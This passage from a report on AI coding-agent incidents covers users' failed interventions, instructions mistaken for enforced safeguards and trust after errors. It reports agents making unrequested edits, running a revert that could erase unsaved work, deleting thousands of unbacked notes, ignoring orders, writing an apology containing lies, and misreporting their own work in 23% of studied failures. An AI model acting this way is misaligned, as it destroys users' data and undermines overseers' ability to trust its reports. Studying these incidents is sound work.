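Stopping the agent didn't always help. The user's intervention fully contained the problem in six of Yan's 30 cases and failed in eight. One person typed "STOP" when Gemini CLI began making edits they hadn't requested. The agent stopped editing but then reversed its changes with a command that could also erase unsaved work.

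All three kinds of evidence also indicate that written instructions are unreliable safeguards. In five of Yan's incidents, people had relied on an instruction as if the software enforced it. One person had asked Gemini CLI, in an unpunctuated sentence, to leave recent files alone, show a list of old ones and then delete them. It deleted thousands of current notes that had no backup. A commenter pointed out that the sentence was easy to misread, so Gemini CLI may have both misunderstood the request and skipped a confirmation.

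In 17 other incidents, the user had a real control but couldn't see what it covered. For example, one person's safety rules loaded only when Claude Code opened files with a particular tool, but it edited the files another way. This is a form of the mode confusion that pilots experience, except that the user knows a protection is on and is wrong about where it applies.

Incidents make failures look much more severe than logs do. Tang and colleagues found damage that was hard to reverse in only 11 of their 16,118 cases, and about 90% did no harm beyond wasted effort and lost trust. But in nearly all the failures that were visibly resolved, the developer had to object first. The low rate of lasting damage therefore depends partly on people continuing to check the agent's work.

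### Trust after an agent's error

Lemkin was still positive about Replit's agent at the end of the eighth day, despite earlier problems. After the deletion, he asked how anyone could use it for live systems if it ignored orders. Some users in Yan's incidents added automatic checks on the agent's edits, moved their rules to a place where the agent would always load them, or refused to press "Continue" until they could see what it would repeat. They kept using the agent but relied less on it to obey. Most of the reports end there, so it's unclear whether these new habits lasted.

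There are few controlled studies of developers' trust after such errors, and none closely matches the exoskeleton and gripper experiments. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a paper on security and coding assistants, cites research in which explicit attempts to repair trust helped restore it after AI failures. But an apology does little good if it's inaccurate. Replit's agent wrote an apology email for earlier mistakes at Lemkin's request, and he said the email contained lies or half-truths. In the sessions Tang and colleagues studied, 23% of the failures involved an agent misreporting its own work, for example by claiming a feature worked when it didn't.

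Usage logs could show how people respond to an agent's error, such as whether they return to manual approval and for how long. Anthropic's published figures group users by experience and don't separate those whose agent has just made a serious mistake. Even a return to manual approval would be hard to interpret, because a user who no longer trusts the agent may click through approval prompts as quickly as everyone else.
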